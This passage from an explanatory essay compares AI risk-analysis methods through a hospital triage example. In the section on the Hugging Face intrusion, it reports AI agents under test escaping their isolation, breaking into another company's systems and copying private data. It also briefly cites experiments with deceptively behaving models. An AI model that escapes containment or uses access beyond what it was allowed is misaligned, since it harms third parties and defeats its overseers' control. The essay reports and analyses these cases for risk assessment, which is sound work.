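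An analyst begins with the first-order risks, examines the factors that raise or lower each one, and then maps how each could lead to second-order risks. The analyst estimates likelihood and severity only after this mapping, and Tan and colleagues leave that task to conventional methods. If the system is not vulnerable to a first-order risk, the analyst can drop the second-order risks that depend on it.

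This is useful to developers because it connects a harm with a decision they can still change. The hospital's data team can see that unequal treatment of patients may begin with its choice of records, months before the first patient arrives. The division also does not require a central event.

Tan and colleagues put several of the risks in the wrong category. They define discrimination risk partly as a system performing disproportionately poorly for some groups. The data team could measure this property of the model before anyone uses it, yet they class it as second-order. They class application risk as first-order, but it includes how many people the system affects and how serious its actions are, which are facts about consequences. Organizational risk is damage to a company's finances or reputation after a system harms safety, fairness or privacy, so by the logic of the scheme it should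 be third-order. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order risks exist but don't explore them.

They also claim that addressing first-order risks will naturally reduce second-order ones. This is true of harms that start with a fault, but less so of their own example of self-driving cars, which may work perfectly and still put more vehicles on the road by leading people to give up public transport. For this reason, Khlaaf (2023) insists in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that safety must cover harm from a system that does exactly what its makers intended.

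The three methods place the parts of the triage example as follows. The rows run roughly in causal order.

| Part of the example | Bow tie centred on the ranking error | STPA of the emergency department | First and second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative training data | Cause | Part of a loss scenario | First-order (data) |
| Lower accuracy for one group | Cause | Part of a loss scenario | Second-order (discrimination) |
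| Model ranks an urgent patient too low | Top event | Part of a loss scenario | The failure that connects the orders |
| Overreliance by nurses | Weak barrier on the right | Part of a loss scenario | First-order (misapplication or control) |
| Delayed treatment | Consequence | Hazard | Second-order (safety), if it injures someone |
| Loss of public trust | Consequence | Loss | Second-order (organization) |

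The labels in the bow-tie and STPA columns run in order from cause to harm. Those in the last column go from first order to second order and back, so they don't mark a single division between events and consequences, but an analyst can still use them as a checklist for developers. The bow tie is the most convenient of the three for estimating probabilities because it has an event that can be counted, as long as the analyst splits that event whenever different causes lead to different consequences.

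### Harm without a distinct event

Harm that builds up slowly is hard to analyse with any of the three methods, though harder with some than with others. Suppose the nurses follow the model's rankings for years and gradually lose their skill at judging urgency. The loss does not happen at any particular moment, so an analyst drawing a bow-tie diagram has no event to put in the centre.

The hospital could define an event by setting a threshold. Suppose that nurses working without the model recognise 95% of urgent patients at first, and that this share falls by one percentage point every three months. The event happens after 15 months if the threshold is 90%, and after 30 months if it is 85%. The decline is the same in both cases, so the difference in timing comes only from the choice of threshold. A threshold is still useful because staff can use it to decide when to start retraining.

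STPA handles the case more naturally because it defines hazards as states, and "nurses cannot rank patients without the model" describes a state. The danger to patients then depends on an ordinary event, such as a computer failure that forces the nurses to work without the model. For the nurses, the loss of skill may already be a harm, because it makes them worse at their job and perhaps less employable. The analyst should therefore record the loss of skill both as a cause of harm to patients and as a harm to nurses.

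Loss of trust can also come from many small disappointments, none of which would have mattered alone, and it may not require a harmful event. Tan and colleagues describe a police department that damaged its reputation by trying out a robot the public thought might cause harm. Similarly, the hospital could lose its patients' trust as soon as a newspaper reports that it has bought the model. A chain that allows trust to fall only after delayed treatment omits this possibility.

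### Harm that consists in the event

A privacy violation raises the opposite problem. Suppose a staff member uses the triage system to look up a neighbour's medical record out of curiosity, tells nobody and forgets it. The neighbour never finds out. Many people would say the harm was complete when the record appeared on the screen. If so, the harm cannot be separated from the event.

The sources disagree about such cases. Leveson and Thomas list the leak of sensitive information as a loss, alongside injury and property damage. Tan and colleagues define privacy risk as loss or harm *from* a leak, which makes the leak an event and puts the harm later. The disagreement is about what people are entitled to. The neighbour is already worse off if control over one's medical record is valuable in itself, but not if it is valuable only because it prevents fraud or embarrassment.

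Discrimination can work the same way. Suppose the model ranks a patient low because of the group the patient belongs to, and the nurse corrects the ranking before anyone has to wait. A measure of waiting time records no loss, but the patient may reasonably feel wronged.

An analyst can handle these cases by recording the violation and any later harms as separate consequences. If a leak exposes 1,000 records and 20 patients then lose money to fraud, the table should show 1,000 violations and 20 financial losses, because those 20 patients suffered two different harms. The analyst would count the fraud twice by also rating the violation as more severe because it might lead to fraud.

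### Risk, hazard and harm in published work

Khlaaf found that published work on AI often uses "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although safety and security engineers distinguish them. She uses "hazard" for a condition, as in the hospital example, and "threat" for an undesirable event that affects the security of a system.

The terms are hard to keep apart, as a dispute over one taxonomy shows. AIAAIC, an independent project, maintains a public repository of more than 1,500 incidents and issues involving AI, algorithms and automation. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) used the repository to develop a taxonomy of nine types of harm and 69 specific harms. Members of their working group tested early versions by classifying 39 incidents, which produced over 1,000 annotations. They wanted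 the taxonomy to list harms, not causes or risks, so that it would apply to any technology.

Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, complain that the International AI Safety Report, prepared for the 2025 summit in Paris, described a taxonomy Pownall co-wrote as a taxonomy of hazards. As a co-author and the founder of AIAAIC, Pownall has a stake in the matter. He and Kanayama believe such mistakes matter in practice because companies that speak of risks can present existing damage as speculation and avoid responsibility for it.

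Their complaint is fair for most of the taxonomy, since physical injury and a damaged reputation are harms, not hazards. But Abercrombie and colleagues define financial harm as the *use or misuse* of a system in a way that damages someone's interests, and they define human rights violations similarly. Using a system is an event, and the damage is its consequence. Annotators can also mark a harm as "potential" when reports suggest that it is reasonably likely to occur, whereas Pownall and Kanayama define harm as damage that has already occurred. Because the list includes harmful uses and potential harms, a reader could see why someone called some of them hazards.

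Pownall and Kanayama find similar mistakes elsewhere. A Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, which is clearly wrong because a missing safeguard injures nobody until something else goes wrong. They also object to Critch and Russell counting security breaches as harms, but that case is less clear. A breach may expose private records, and Leveson and Thomas would count that exposure as a loss. Pownall and Kanayama's own definition of risks as negative impacts that *will* occur is too strong, since many risks never materialise.

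The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards by whether harm has occurred. Its 2024 definitions apply both terms to an event, circumstance or series of events. It is an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly lead to an incident. This distinction suits a reporting system, because an official can usually find out whether someone was harmed without tracing the whole causal chain. But the definitions don't specify which link in the chain is the event, because "directly or indirectly" covers every link from the training data to the long wait, and "series of events" covers all of them together.

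Under the OECD definitions, a hazard can also be an event, which it cannot be for Khlaaf or in STPA. If the model ranks an urgent patient too low and the nurse immediately corrects it, the error is a hazard under the OECD definitions, because it could plausibly have led to an injury. In an STPA of the emergency department, no hazard has occurred, because the patient did not wait too long. For Khlaaf, the hazard is the condition that made the error possible, and it remains after the nurse's correction. Hospitals using different definitions therefore could not compare their hazard counts.

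### A real case: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the tests measured the models' cybersecurity abilities with certain safeguards switched off. It describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test tasks. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and made the incident public on 21 July.

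Almost every link in the published accounts could be the event, and almost every one is also a consequence:

| What happened | As a consequence | As an event |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested agents with some safeguards off | It followed from the aim of measuring the models' full abilities | It made the later steps possible |
| The agents got past the controls that isolated the tests | It followed from their attempts to solve the tasks | It gave them access to outside systems |
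| The agents entered Hugging Face's systems | It followed from the failed isolation and from weaknesses at Hugging Face | It exposed private data |
| Internal datasets and user credentials became exposed, and the agents copied four private code repositories | It followed from the intrusion | It could lead to misuse of the data |
| OpenAI announced stricter controls on its tests | It followed from the discovery of the intrusion | It could make a repetition less likely |

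The details of the exposed data come from ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, and those of the copied repositories come from Avcioglu. Consequences can also be welcome, as in the last row.

The starting date is also uncertain. OpenAI's report describes agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May, and an internal outage that agents caused in early July. If the hazardous event is the intrusion, it lasted three days. If it is the first unexpected behaviour of this kind, it began about two months earlier, and the outage was an early harm to OpenAI itself. The earlier date is more useful to someone asking when OpenAI could have stepped in.

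OpenAI and Hugging Face would draw different bow-tie diagrams. For OpenAI, the natural top event is agents getting out of a test, and the intrusion is one of the consequences. Hugging Face's top event would be an outsider getting in, with OpenAI's agents as only one cause on the left of the diagram, alongside human criminals. Their STPAs would differ in the same way, because OpenAI controls its tests and Hugging Face controls access to its own data.

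Khlaaf's distinction between safety and security explains why both diagrams are right. Safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security means preventing the surroundings from harming a system. The intrusion was a failure of safety at OpenAI and of security at Hugging Face. The intrusion fits the scheme of Tan and colleagues less well, because their examples of security risk are attacks on a machine-learning system, and here the attackers were machine-learning systems.

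OpenAI called the affair both a "warning shot" and an "unprecedented cyber incident". In the OECD's terms, a warning shot would be a hazard. The escape from the test was at least a hazard, because it could plausibly have led to harm. Whether the intrusion was an incident depends partly on the unsettled question of whether exposing private data is itself a harm. If it is, harm occurred in July. If only misuse of the data counts, the published accounts describe a serious hazard, plus whatever time and money Hugging Face spent on repairs.

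A public database could easily list the same incident twice, once as the escape of OpenAI's agents and once as the breach at Hugging Face. Both entries would be accurate, and both would include the same exposed datasets and credentials. The breach is a consequence in the first entry and the event in the second, so anyone adding up the year's damage would have to notice the overlap to avoid counting it twice.

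## How exposure and vulnerability change the consequences

How much harm an event causes depends partly on who and what is exposed to it and how vulnerable they are. An earthquake in an empty desert may hurt nobody, while one of equal strength under a city of brick houses may kill thousands. Researchers who study natural disasters therefore divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) applied this division to AI in *AI-Related Risk*.

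When risk is divided into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, a description of the hazard also covers its magnitude and often its probability. Exposure is who and what could be harmed, including buildings and infrastructure. Vulnerability is how susceptible they are to the hazard's effects. For a volcano, the eruption is the hazard, the people and houses within its reach are exposed, and a lack of shelters or evacuation plans makes them more vulnerable. An eruption is an event, so "hazard" here covers the hazardous event as well as the condition behind it.

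Zanotti and colleagues accept the common definition of risk as a combination of probability and magnitude, which the EU's AI Act also uses. But they find it too coarse for deciding what to do, because hazard, exposure and vulnerability each have different remedies. Nobody can stop a volcanic eruption, but a government can reduce exposure by refusing building permits near the volcano, or reduce vulnerability by building shelters. When the hazard comes from a technology, people can sometimes remove the hazard itself, as several countries did by banning asbestos.

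### Systems whose risk comes mainly from one component

A system that detects skin cancer is the main example of a high hazard. Even if it is more accurate than a doctor, it can miss a cancer, and the patient may die. Recommender systems, which choose the videos and advertisements people see online, are an example of high exposure. One bad suggestion does little damage, but these systems influence almost everyone who uses a popular platform, so any manipulation or loss of privacy affects a huge number of people. AI's energy use exposes even people who never use AI, because the resulting greenhouse gases affect the whole planet.

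Zanotti and colleagues use social robots that keep older adults company or help teach children with autism as their example of vulnerability. Most of the robots' errors are social, such as misreading an emotion, and the robots usually work with a few people in a controlled setting. The concern is that these people are easier to hurt.

It is not clear that the risk in the skin-cancer example comes mainly from hazard. A recommender system misjudges people too, and the cancer detector's mistakes are worse largely because a patient with an undetected tumour has much more to lose, which is a fact about the patient. Zanotti and colleagues count this under hazard because they include the size of the possible harm there, so an analyst who then rates the patient's vulnerability separately could count it twice. It is safer to treat the label "mainly hazard" as advice on where to look first for a remedy.

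The division is also useful when nobody can list the hazards in advance. People use large language models for purposes their developers never planned, so Zanotti and colleagues suggest releasing such systems to a limited number of users at first and prioritizing the protection of vulnerable groups. They acknowledge that some risks may appear only when a great many people use a system, and that a small trial would miss them.

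### The same error in two hospitals

Suppose the hospital with the triage model is well staffed, and an understaffed hospital installs the same model. Both hospitals receive the same number of urgent patients, and the model makes the same number of errors at each. At the understaffed hospital, nurses have less time to check the ranking, and patients near the bottom of the queue wait longer for a doctor.

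| | Well-staffed hospital | Understaffed hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients ranked too low | 300 | 300 |
| Nurse corrects the error | 225 patients, 12 minutes' extra wait | 100 patients, 30 minutes' extra wait |
| Nurse accepts the error | 75 patients, 2 hours' extra wait | 200 patients, 5 hours' extra wait |
| Total extra waiting | 195 hours | 1,050 hours |
| Average per error | 39 minutes | 3.5 hours |

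Suppose a patient has slow internal bleeding, and surgeons can save them by operating within four hours. The model receives the same age, complaint and vital signs at the well-staffed and understaffed hospitals, so it gives the patient the same low ranking at both. A nurse will probably notice the mistake at the well-staffed hospital, where the patient loses 12 minutes, but probably not at the understaffed one, where the patient dies.

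An entry such as "model ranks an urgent patient too low" therefore cannot be given a severity until someone specifies who is waiting and in what kind of department. The firm that sells the model could report the average across the two hospitals, about two hours per error, but that is more than three times the average at one hospital and well below the average at the other. "Unrepresentative training data" is even harder to rate, because the analyst would also have to know how many errors the data causes. The same problem affects ratings of whole sectors, such as those that *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* collected from experts, because both hospitals belong to the same sector.

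The table holds exposure constant. If the understaffed hospital had twice as many patients and twice as many staff, it would have 600 errors and 2,100 hours of extra waiting, but each error would make a patient wait no longer than before. Greater exposure increases the number of people harmed without changing how badly each is harmed, which depends on vulnerability. The equal error rates are a simplification, because the same model would make more errors at a hospital that serves more patients from the poorly represented group.

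A column headed "vulnerability" must also state whose vulnerability it records. Zanotti and colleagues apply the term to the people or assets at risk, and they include circumstances that leave people defenceless, such as a shortage of nurses. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (2023), a review of assessment frameworks, instead defines vulnerability as a characteristic of the AI system or related artefacts. Under that definition, a flaw in the model could be a vulnerability, but the shortage of nurses is not. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to both the system and its users.

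### A scenario-based method for the EU AI Act

The AI Act would treat the two hospitals' models alike, because a system's intended use largely determines its risk tier. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems with strict duties, limited-risk systems that must be transparent, and minimal-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes the triage of emergency patients, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

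Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, criticised this approach while the Act was still a draft. They argued that fixed tiers ignore how hazards, exposed values and vulnerabilities combine in a particular setting, so the rules may be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. Their alternative adapts a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, and has four steps:

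1. Describe a concrete scenario and list the factors, or "drivers", that affect its hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. Response means the safeguards that already exist.
2. Work out how the drivers act on one another. They may arise separately and add up, have a particular effect in combination, or set one another off in a cascade.
3. Estimate the likelihood from the hazard and the response, and the severity from the hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A grid with five levels of each then gives one of the Act's four tiers.
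4. Test whether that tier's rules are proportionate to the values at stake.

Novelli and colleagues illustrate the method with a system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its hazards include poor training data and opacity, which together can produce discrimination that nobody notices. Defendants are exposed, as are values such as their right to a defence. Ethnicity and poverty can make defendants more vulnerable, and so can judges who know too little about data and rely too heavily on the prediction. One response is a rule that bans the use of postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background.

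An analyst who applied the method to the hospitals would have to decide how to classify the missing check by a nurse. Novelli and colleagues list human oversight as a response and a lack of control procedures as a vulnerability, so the missing check could raise both the likelihood and the severity. The analyst can avoid this by defining the event first. If the event is a long wait, the missing check makes it more likely, and the length of the queue makes it more severe.

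The third step has a more serious gap, because the grid gives likelihood as a percentage without specifying what it is a percentage of. Long waits affect 1.5% of urgent patients at the well-staffed hospital and 4% at the understaffed one, which puts both in the lowest column. If the harm is "moderate" at the well-staffed hospital and "major" at the understaffed one, the grid rates the risk as minimal at the first and limited at the second. But at least one long wait a year is almost certain at either hospital, so if likelihood is measured per year, the ratings become high and unacceptable. The method rates the risk higher at the understaffed hospital either way, but whether the model is legal can depend on the unit chosen.

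For the fourth step, Novelli and colleagues use a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. In simplified notation:

W = (I × A) / (C × B)

Here I is how strongly a tier's rules interfere with the value the system serves, such as fast treatment, and C is how important it is in this scenario to protect a competing value, such as patients' safety. A and B are the general importance of the two values. The grades are 1, 2, 4 and 16. For I, the tiers receive these grades in order, from minimal to unacceptable. Novelli and colleagues suggest that a result between 1 and 4 is proportionate. A result below 1 means the rules are too soft, and a result above 4 means they are too strict.

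If speed and safety are equally important in general, A and B cancel out. Suppose C is 2 at the well-staffed hospital. The high-risk tier scores 4/2 = 2 and the limited-risk tier 2/2 = 1, so both pass and the test does not show which is better. If C is 16 at the understaffed hospital, the high-risk tier scores 4/16 = 0.25, and only a ban passes (16/16 = 1). The formula is better for rejecting extreme choices than for finding the right one, and its results depend heavily on grades that people assign by judgement.

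A ban might also harm the patients it is meant to protect. Novelli and colleagues want assessors to consider what people lose when a system is banned and how risky its replacement would be. If the tired nurses at the understaffed hospital would rank 400 urgent patients too low without the model, removing it could make the waits longer.

### What would change in the Act

The most ambitious form of the method would let the same system fall into any of the four tiers, depending on the scenario. Novelli and colleagues call this the least practicable of the three uses they propose. Broad categories make systems easier to approve and monitor. Without them, national authorities would have to assess many individual cases, and might reach different results in different countries. A supplier also needs to know its duties before it sells a model, and it could hardly plan for them if a change in a hospital's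 staffing could change the tier.

The other two uses would leave the tiers in place. An organisation that deploys a system classed as high-risk could use the method to show that its own risk is not significant, and so avoid some of the duties. This would help the well-staffed hospital, but a hospital that assesses itself has an interest in a low result. The method could also structure the internal risk management that the Act requires for high-risk systems. This seems the best use, because a hospital knows its own staffing and queues and can act on what it finds without waiting for a regulator to change the model's tier.

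The Act has kept its tiers. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses to December 2027 but left the core requirements unchanged, according to National Law Review. Ferrigno and colleagues, including two who helped write the 2024 proposal, still object that classification by intended use may settle in advance how the law balances competing rights.

### When the system creates the vulnerability

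An AI system can make its own users vulnerable, so an analyst may not be able to change one component and leave the others alone, as the division into components seems to assume. Suppose the supplier improves the triage model so that it ranks 200 urgent patients too low each year instead of 300. An analyst who holds everything else constant will expect the extra waiting at the well-staffed hospital to fall by a third, from 195 hours to 130.

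The nurses, however, now see fewer mistakes and check less carefully. If they catch only 50 of the 200 errors, 150 patients wait an extra two hours and the total rises to 310 hours. Patients are then worse off than before, even though the hazard has fallen. The hospital might also dismiss some triage nurses because the model seems reliable. Buying the model would then have caused the staff shortage, which seemed like part of the setting in the comparison of the two hospitals.

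None of the sources claims that hazard, exposure and vulnerability are independent. Zanotti and colleagues point out that a recommender system can exploit its users' weaknesses to sell them things, and that risk always results from all three components together. In the framework that Novelli and colleagues use, drivers can trigger one another. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) writes risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, but adds that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction".

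The best reply to the objection is that a description of risk at a given time does not need independent components. A rectangle's area is its length times its width, even if stretching it lengthwise makes it narrower. Likewise, the hospital can correctly calculate this year's waiting from this year's errors, patients and missed corrections, whatever caused the nurses to check less. It needs to know how the components affect one another only to predict what a change will do.

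This reply preserves the analysis as a description, but it means the components can't be scored separately and then added up. The understaffed hospital has 855 more hours of extra waiting than the well-staffed one, partly because its nurses correct fewer errors and partly because each wait is longer. An analyst who starts from the well-staffed hospital and changes the number of corrections first will attribute 225 of those hours to the missing corrections. One who changes the length of the waits first will attribute about 560 hours to them. Neither figure is wrong, and they would differ even if staffing had no effect on how carefully nurses checked.

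To predict consequences, the hospital has to keep measuring vulnerability after it installs the model. Every few months, it could ask nurses to rank a sample of patients before they see the model's ranking. If the nurses' accuracy falls while the model's improves, the hospital will know it can't rely on their check as much as it did in the first year.

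## How risks interact, and when they can be added

One risk interacts with another if it changes the other's likelihood or consequences. For example, two risks interact when nurses check less carefully because the model has improved. Rewording the list of risks doesn't remove this interaction, because it depends on what happens in the hospital. Overlap depends on the wording of the list, so a better list can often remove it.

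Interaction and double counting often occur together, as when poor training data lowers the model's accuracy and the same waits are counted under both risks. But risks can also interact without sharing any harm. Suppose the hospital pharmacy falls behind, and some nurses leave the emergency department to fetch medicines. The remaining nurses will miss more of the model's errors, so the pharmacy delay makes it more likely that patients will wait too long in the queue. Those patients are not the ones whose medicines are late, so no harm is counted twice.

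*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats understanding how risks relate to each other as part of working out how large they are. Many lists of risks leave these relationships out. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) analyses its risks one at a time but acknowledges that real risks are far more connected. It gives a hypothetical example in which an AI race creates tension between states, and an authoritarian regime then uses AI in a cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system.

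### Four forms of interaction

A shared cause can make simultaneous failures far more likely without changing the expected number of failures. Suppose ten hospitals use the same triage model, and at each of them it fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten occur on a given day is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero. If every failure comes from a faulty update that the supplier sends to all ten hospitals, the chance is 1%. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a day in both cases. When all ten fail together, patients can't be sent to a neighbouring hospital with a working model.

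In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual paper on extreme risks, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish correlation between failures from propagation, in which one failure causes the next. They warn that failures can be correlated even when none of them causes another.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) identifies foundation models, the large general models on which many companies build their products, as a shared cause of failures. A minor defect in such a model can appear in all of those products. Experiments support part of this claim by showing that models that produce insecure code also tend to give malicious advice and act deceptively in unrelated situations. These results are evidence that one flaw can affect several tasks, but they don't show many organisations failing at once.

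In a **cascade**, one failure causes another, which may cause a third. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a power cut that brings down the internet, which then causes further power cuts. They are more cautious about AI, writing that similar dynamics "could—and perhaps already do—arise". A cascade was later observed in the Hugging Face intrusion, when the isolation of OpenAI's tests failed and led to a breach at another company.

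Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe a longer cascade with six stages. An AI agent at a welfare office wrongly labels an applicant "high-risk". Agents at other offices pass the label on, come to agree on it, and use it to direct checks and support. The people affected lose trust in the state, and eventually society fragments. Darius and colleagues constructed this scenario by extrapolating from real cases, including the Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI and Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering alleged debts. Those cases are evidence that automated decisions can treat claimants unfairly, but the autonomous agents that spread and reinforce one another's judgements are hypothetical.

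**Amplification.** One risk can make another more likely or more serious without triggering it. Ahmed, Anni and Rony argue in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) that a heavy mental workload encourages people to take shortcuts and accept an AI system's recommendations. Designers add detailed explanations to help users judge those recommendations, but the explanations may increase the workload and so lead to more overreliance. Ahmed and colleagues draw on research in healthcare and other fields, but they say the strength and direction of the links in their model are largely untested. If the hospital adds an explanation to every ranking, it should measure whether nurses then catch more errors or fewer.

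Amplification can also run in a loop. Suppose each long wait keeps a bed occupied and so causes, on average, r further long waits, which cause others in turn. The total is the original number multiplied by

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r), for r below 1.

The 75 long waits that start with an accepted error grow to about 94 if r is 0.2 and to 375 if r is 0.8. Evidence of reinforcement among AI systems comes mostly from simulations. Darius and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents formed hostile echo chambers on a small social network with no human users or recommendation algorithm.

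**One outcome can prevent another.** Sienicki and Sienicki note that some interactions help institutions absorb or contain a disruption. For example, nurses cannot rely too much on the triage model on a day when it is out of service. A visible mistake can also reduce overreliance. According to Ahmed and colleagues, people sometimes reject an accurate system after seeing it fail once, though the hospital then loses the benefit of a good model. A loss of public trust prevents some ranking errors, since the model cannot misrank patients who stay at home, but those patients may come to more harm there. Risk lists rarely mention this form of interaction. An analyst who ignores it may overestimate the annual harm from overreliance by multiplying the harm on an ordinary day by 365, which counts days when the model was out of service.

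### Adding expected losses

Expected losses add even when the risks depend on one another:

E[L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ] = E[L₁] + E[L₂] + … + E[Lₙ]

Here Lᵢ is the loss under heading i, and E is the expected value. The rule does not require the risks to be independent. If we write each day's losses from two risks in two columns, their combined total is the same whether or not the bad days coincide. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the losses must be in the same unit and cover the same period, nothing may be counted twice, and each estimate must describe its risk in the presence of the others.

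Suppose the hospital's computers fail on 1% of days, adding 40 hours of patient waiting each time, and staff shortages occur on 10% of days and add 20 hours. The expected loss is 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 hours a day. It is still 2.4 hours if every computer failure happens during a staff shortage, as long as neither loss changes when the two coincide. The loss on the worst days is then 60 hours, compared with 40 if the two never coincide.

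In practice a computer failure will cause a greater loss when few nurses are available to rank patients by hand. Suppose the loss is 100 hours and all the failures happen on such days. The expected losses can still be added, giving 1 + 2 = 3 hours a day, but it would be wrong to use the figure of 40 hours, which was measured on a well-staffed day. The analyst must also count the additional 60 hours under only one heading, although both the failure and the shortage were needed to produce them.

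When losses cannot be sensibly divided between headings, Sienicki and Sienicki write the expected loss as E[g(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ; D)], where the X's are the disturbances, D describes how they depend on one another, and g converts each combination of disturbances into one total loss. This avoids dividing the losses but requires evidence about the combinations.

### Adding probabilities

If each of 24 risks has a 10% chance of occurring this year, the sum is 2.4. That cannot be a probability, although it is the correct expected number of risks that occur. The chance that *at least one* occurs is smaller than the sum whenever two can occur together, because a year with two events counts only once. Without any knowledge of how the risks depend on one another, all an analyst can say is that

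max(P₁, …, Pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, P₁ + … + Pₙ)

For two events, the limits follow from the addition rule, which gives the chance of at least one as the sum of their probabilities minus the chance of both. The chance of both is at least zero and at most the smaller probability, so the chance of at least one lies between the larger probability and the sum. Mathematicians call these limits the Boole–Fréchet inequalities.

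If the events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one says nothing about the others, the answer is

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₙ)

Suppose the triage model has a 30% chance of failing in a given month and the scanner a 20% chance.

| How the failures are related | Chance of both | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner fails only in months when the model does | 20% | 30% |
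| Independent | 6% | 44% |
| They never fail in the same month | 0% | 50% |

A shared cause moves the answer towards the lower limit, and so does a cascade in which the model's failure usually causes the scanner to fail. If one failure prevents the other, the answer moves towards the upper limit.

For rare events, assuming independence gives a result near the top of the possible range. If two events have chances of 0.3% and 0.2%, the chance that at least one occurs is between 0.3% and 0.5%, and it is 0.4994% if they are independent. Adding the probabilities of a few rare, independent failures therefore overestimates the total chance only slightly. For the 24 risks of 10% each, the range is 10% to 100%, and independence gives 92%. That figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence, so an analyst should check for shared causes before reporting it.

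### Four harms counted as eight

Take 100 urgent patients at the hospital from the poorly represented group. The model ranks 10 of them too low, and nurses miss 40% of these errors. Suppose every missed error harms the patient:

100 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 4

The 40% is the nurses' miss rate for errors about this group, so the multiplication doesn't assume that the model's errors and the nurses' misses are independent. Using the department's average miss rate of 25% would give 2.5 harmed patients, which is too few.

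Now suppose an analyst has a list with the entries "model error" and "overreliance by nurses", charges 4 harms to each, and reports a total of 8. Only 4 patients came to harm. But neither entry is wrong by itself:

| | Nurses miss 40% of errors | Nurses catch every error |
|---|---|---|
| Model ranks 10 patients too low | 4 harmed | 0 harmed |
| Model ranks nobody too low | 0 harmed | 0 harmed |

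Starting from the present situation, either a perfect model or perfect checking would prevent all 4 harms. In that sense, model errors and failures in checking are each responsible for 100% of the harm, and their shares sum to 200%.

The shares are calculated correctly. Each one compares the present with a different imagined situation, and the same 4 patients are better off in both. The shares would have to sum to 100% only if they divided the patients between the causes, and here no patient can be assigned to just one cause. The analyst's mistake is to add the entries and present the total as a number of harmed people.

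The sum can also be too low. Suppose a low ranking and a broken scanner both delay the same stroke patient, and either delay alone would have been long enough to disable them. Correcting only the ranking or repairing only the scanner would not have prevented the injury, so each has a share of 0%, although doing both would have prevented it.

### Attributable fractions in epidemiology

Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have dealt with joint causes for decades. *Educational note* describes a model that Rothman introduced in 1976, in which "component causes" produce a disease only when they act together. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* gives the example of tuberculosis. Every case requires the bacterium, but the bacterium isn't enough by itself, and overcrowding can be another component. Removing the bacterium would prevent 100% of cases. If less crowded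 housing would prevent 30%, the two shares already sum to 130%.

Such a share is an *attributable fraction*. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, define it as

(P − P₀) / P

where P is the proportion of the population with the disease and P₀ is the proportion who would have it if the factor had always been absent. For the triage model's errors this is (0.04 − 0) / 0.04, or 100%. Ferguson and colleagues also define a joint fraction for removing several factors together. For the model's errors and overreliance, the joint fraction is 100%, so it does not inherit the double counting.

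Researchers sometimes want a joint fraction but have only the separate ones. *Incident type 2 diabetes attributable to suboptimal diet in 184 countries* combines the fractions for individual foods with the formula for independent events, because adding them would overstate the effect of diet as a whole. It notes that the combined fraction may still be too high if the same people tend to have several bad dietary habits.

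A sum can also be too large for reasons other than joint causes. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example of two exposures that no worker has together. The first affects 20% of workers and doubles their risk of cancer, and the second affects 30% and triples it. The separate fractions are 16.7% and 37.5%, which add up to about 54%, but the joint fraction is about 44%.

No cancer in this example needs both exposures, so the discrepancy must have another source. If each of 100 workers has a baseline risk of one unit, the 50 with neither exposure contribute 50 units, the 20 with the first contribute 40, and the 30 with the second contribute 90, for a total of 180. Removing the first exposure would eliminate 20 units, or 11% of the total, and removing the second would eliminate 60, or 33%. These shares correctly add up to the 44% that removing both would eliminate. The published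 fractions are larger because their formula divides the 20 units by 120 and the 60 by 160, each time leaving out the additional cancers from the other exposure. Better estimates that include those cancers correct the sum here, but no better estimate would reduce the hospital's 200% to 100%.

Joint causes also make it risky to draw conclusions from the share of cases not attributed to known causes. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* reports that people have used a figure of about 25% for the major known risk factors of breast cancer to imply that 75% of the disease is not understood. But unknown causes may have contributed to the 25% too. Similarly, in the hospital example, nurses could still prevent many of the harms even when 100% of them are attributed to the model.

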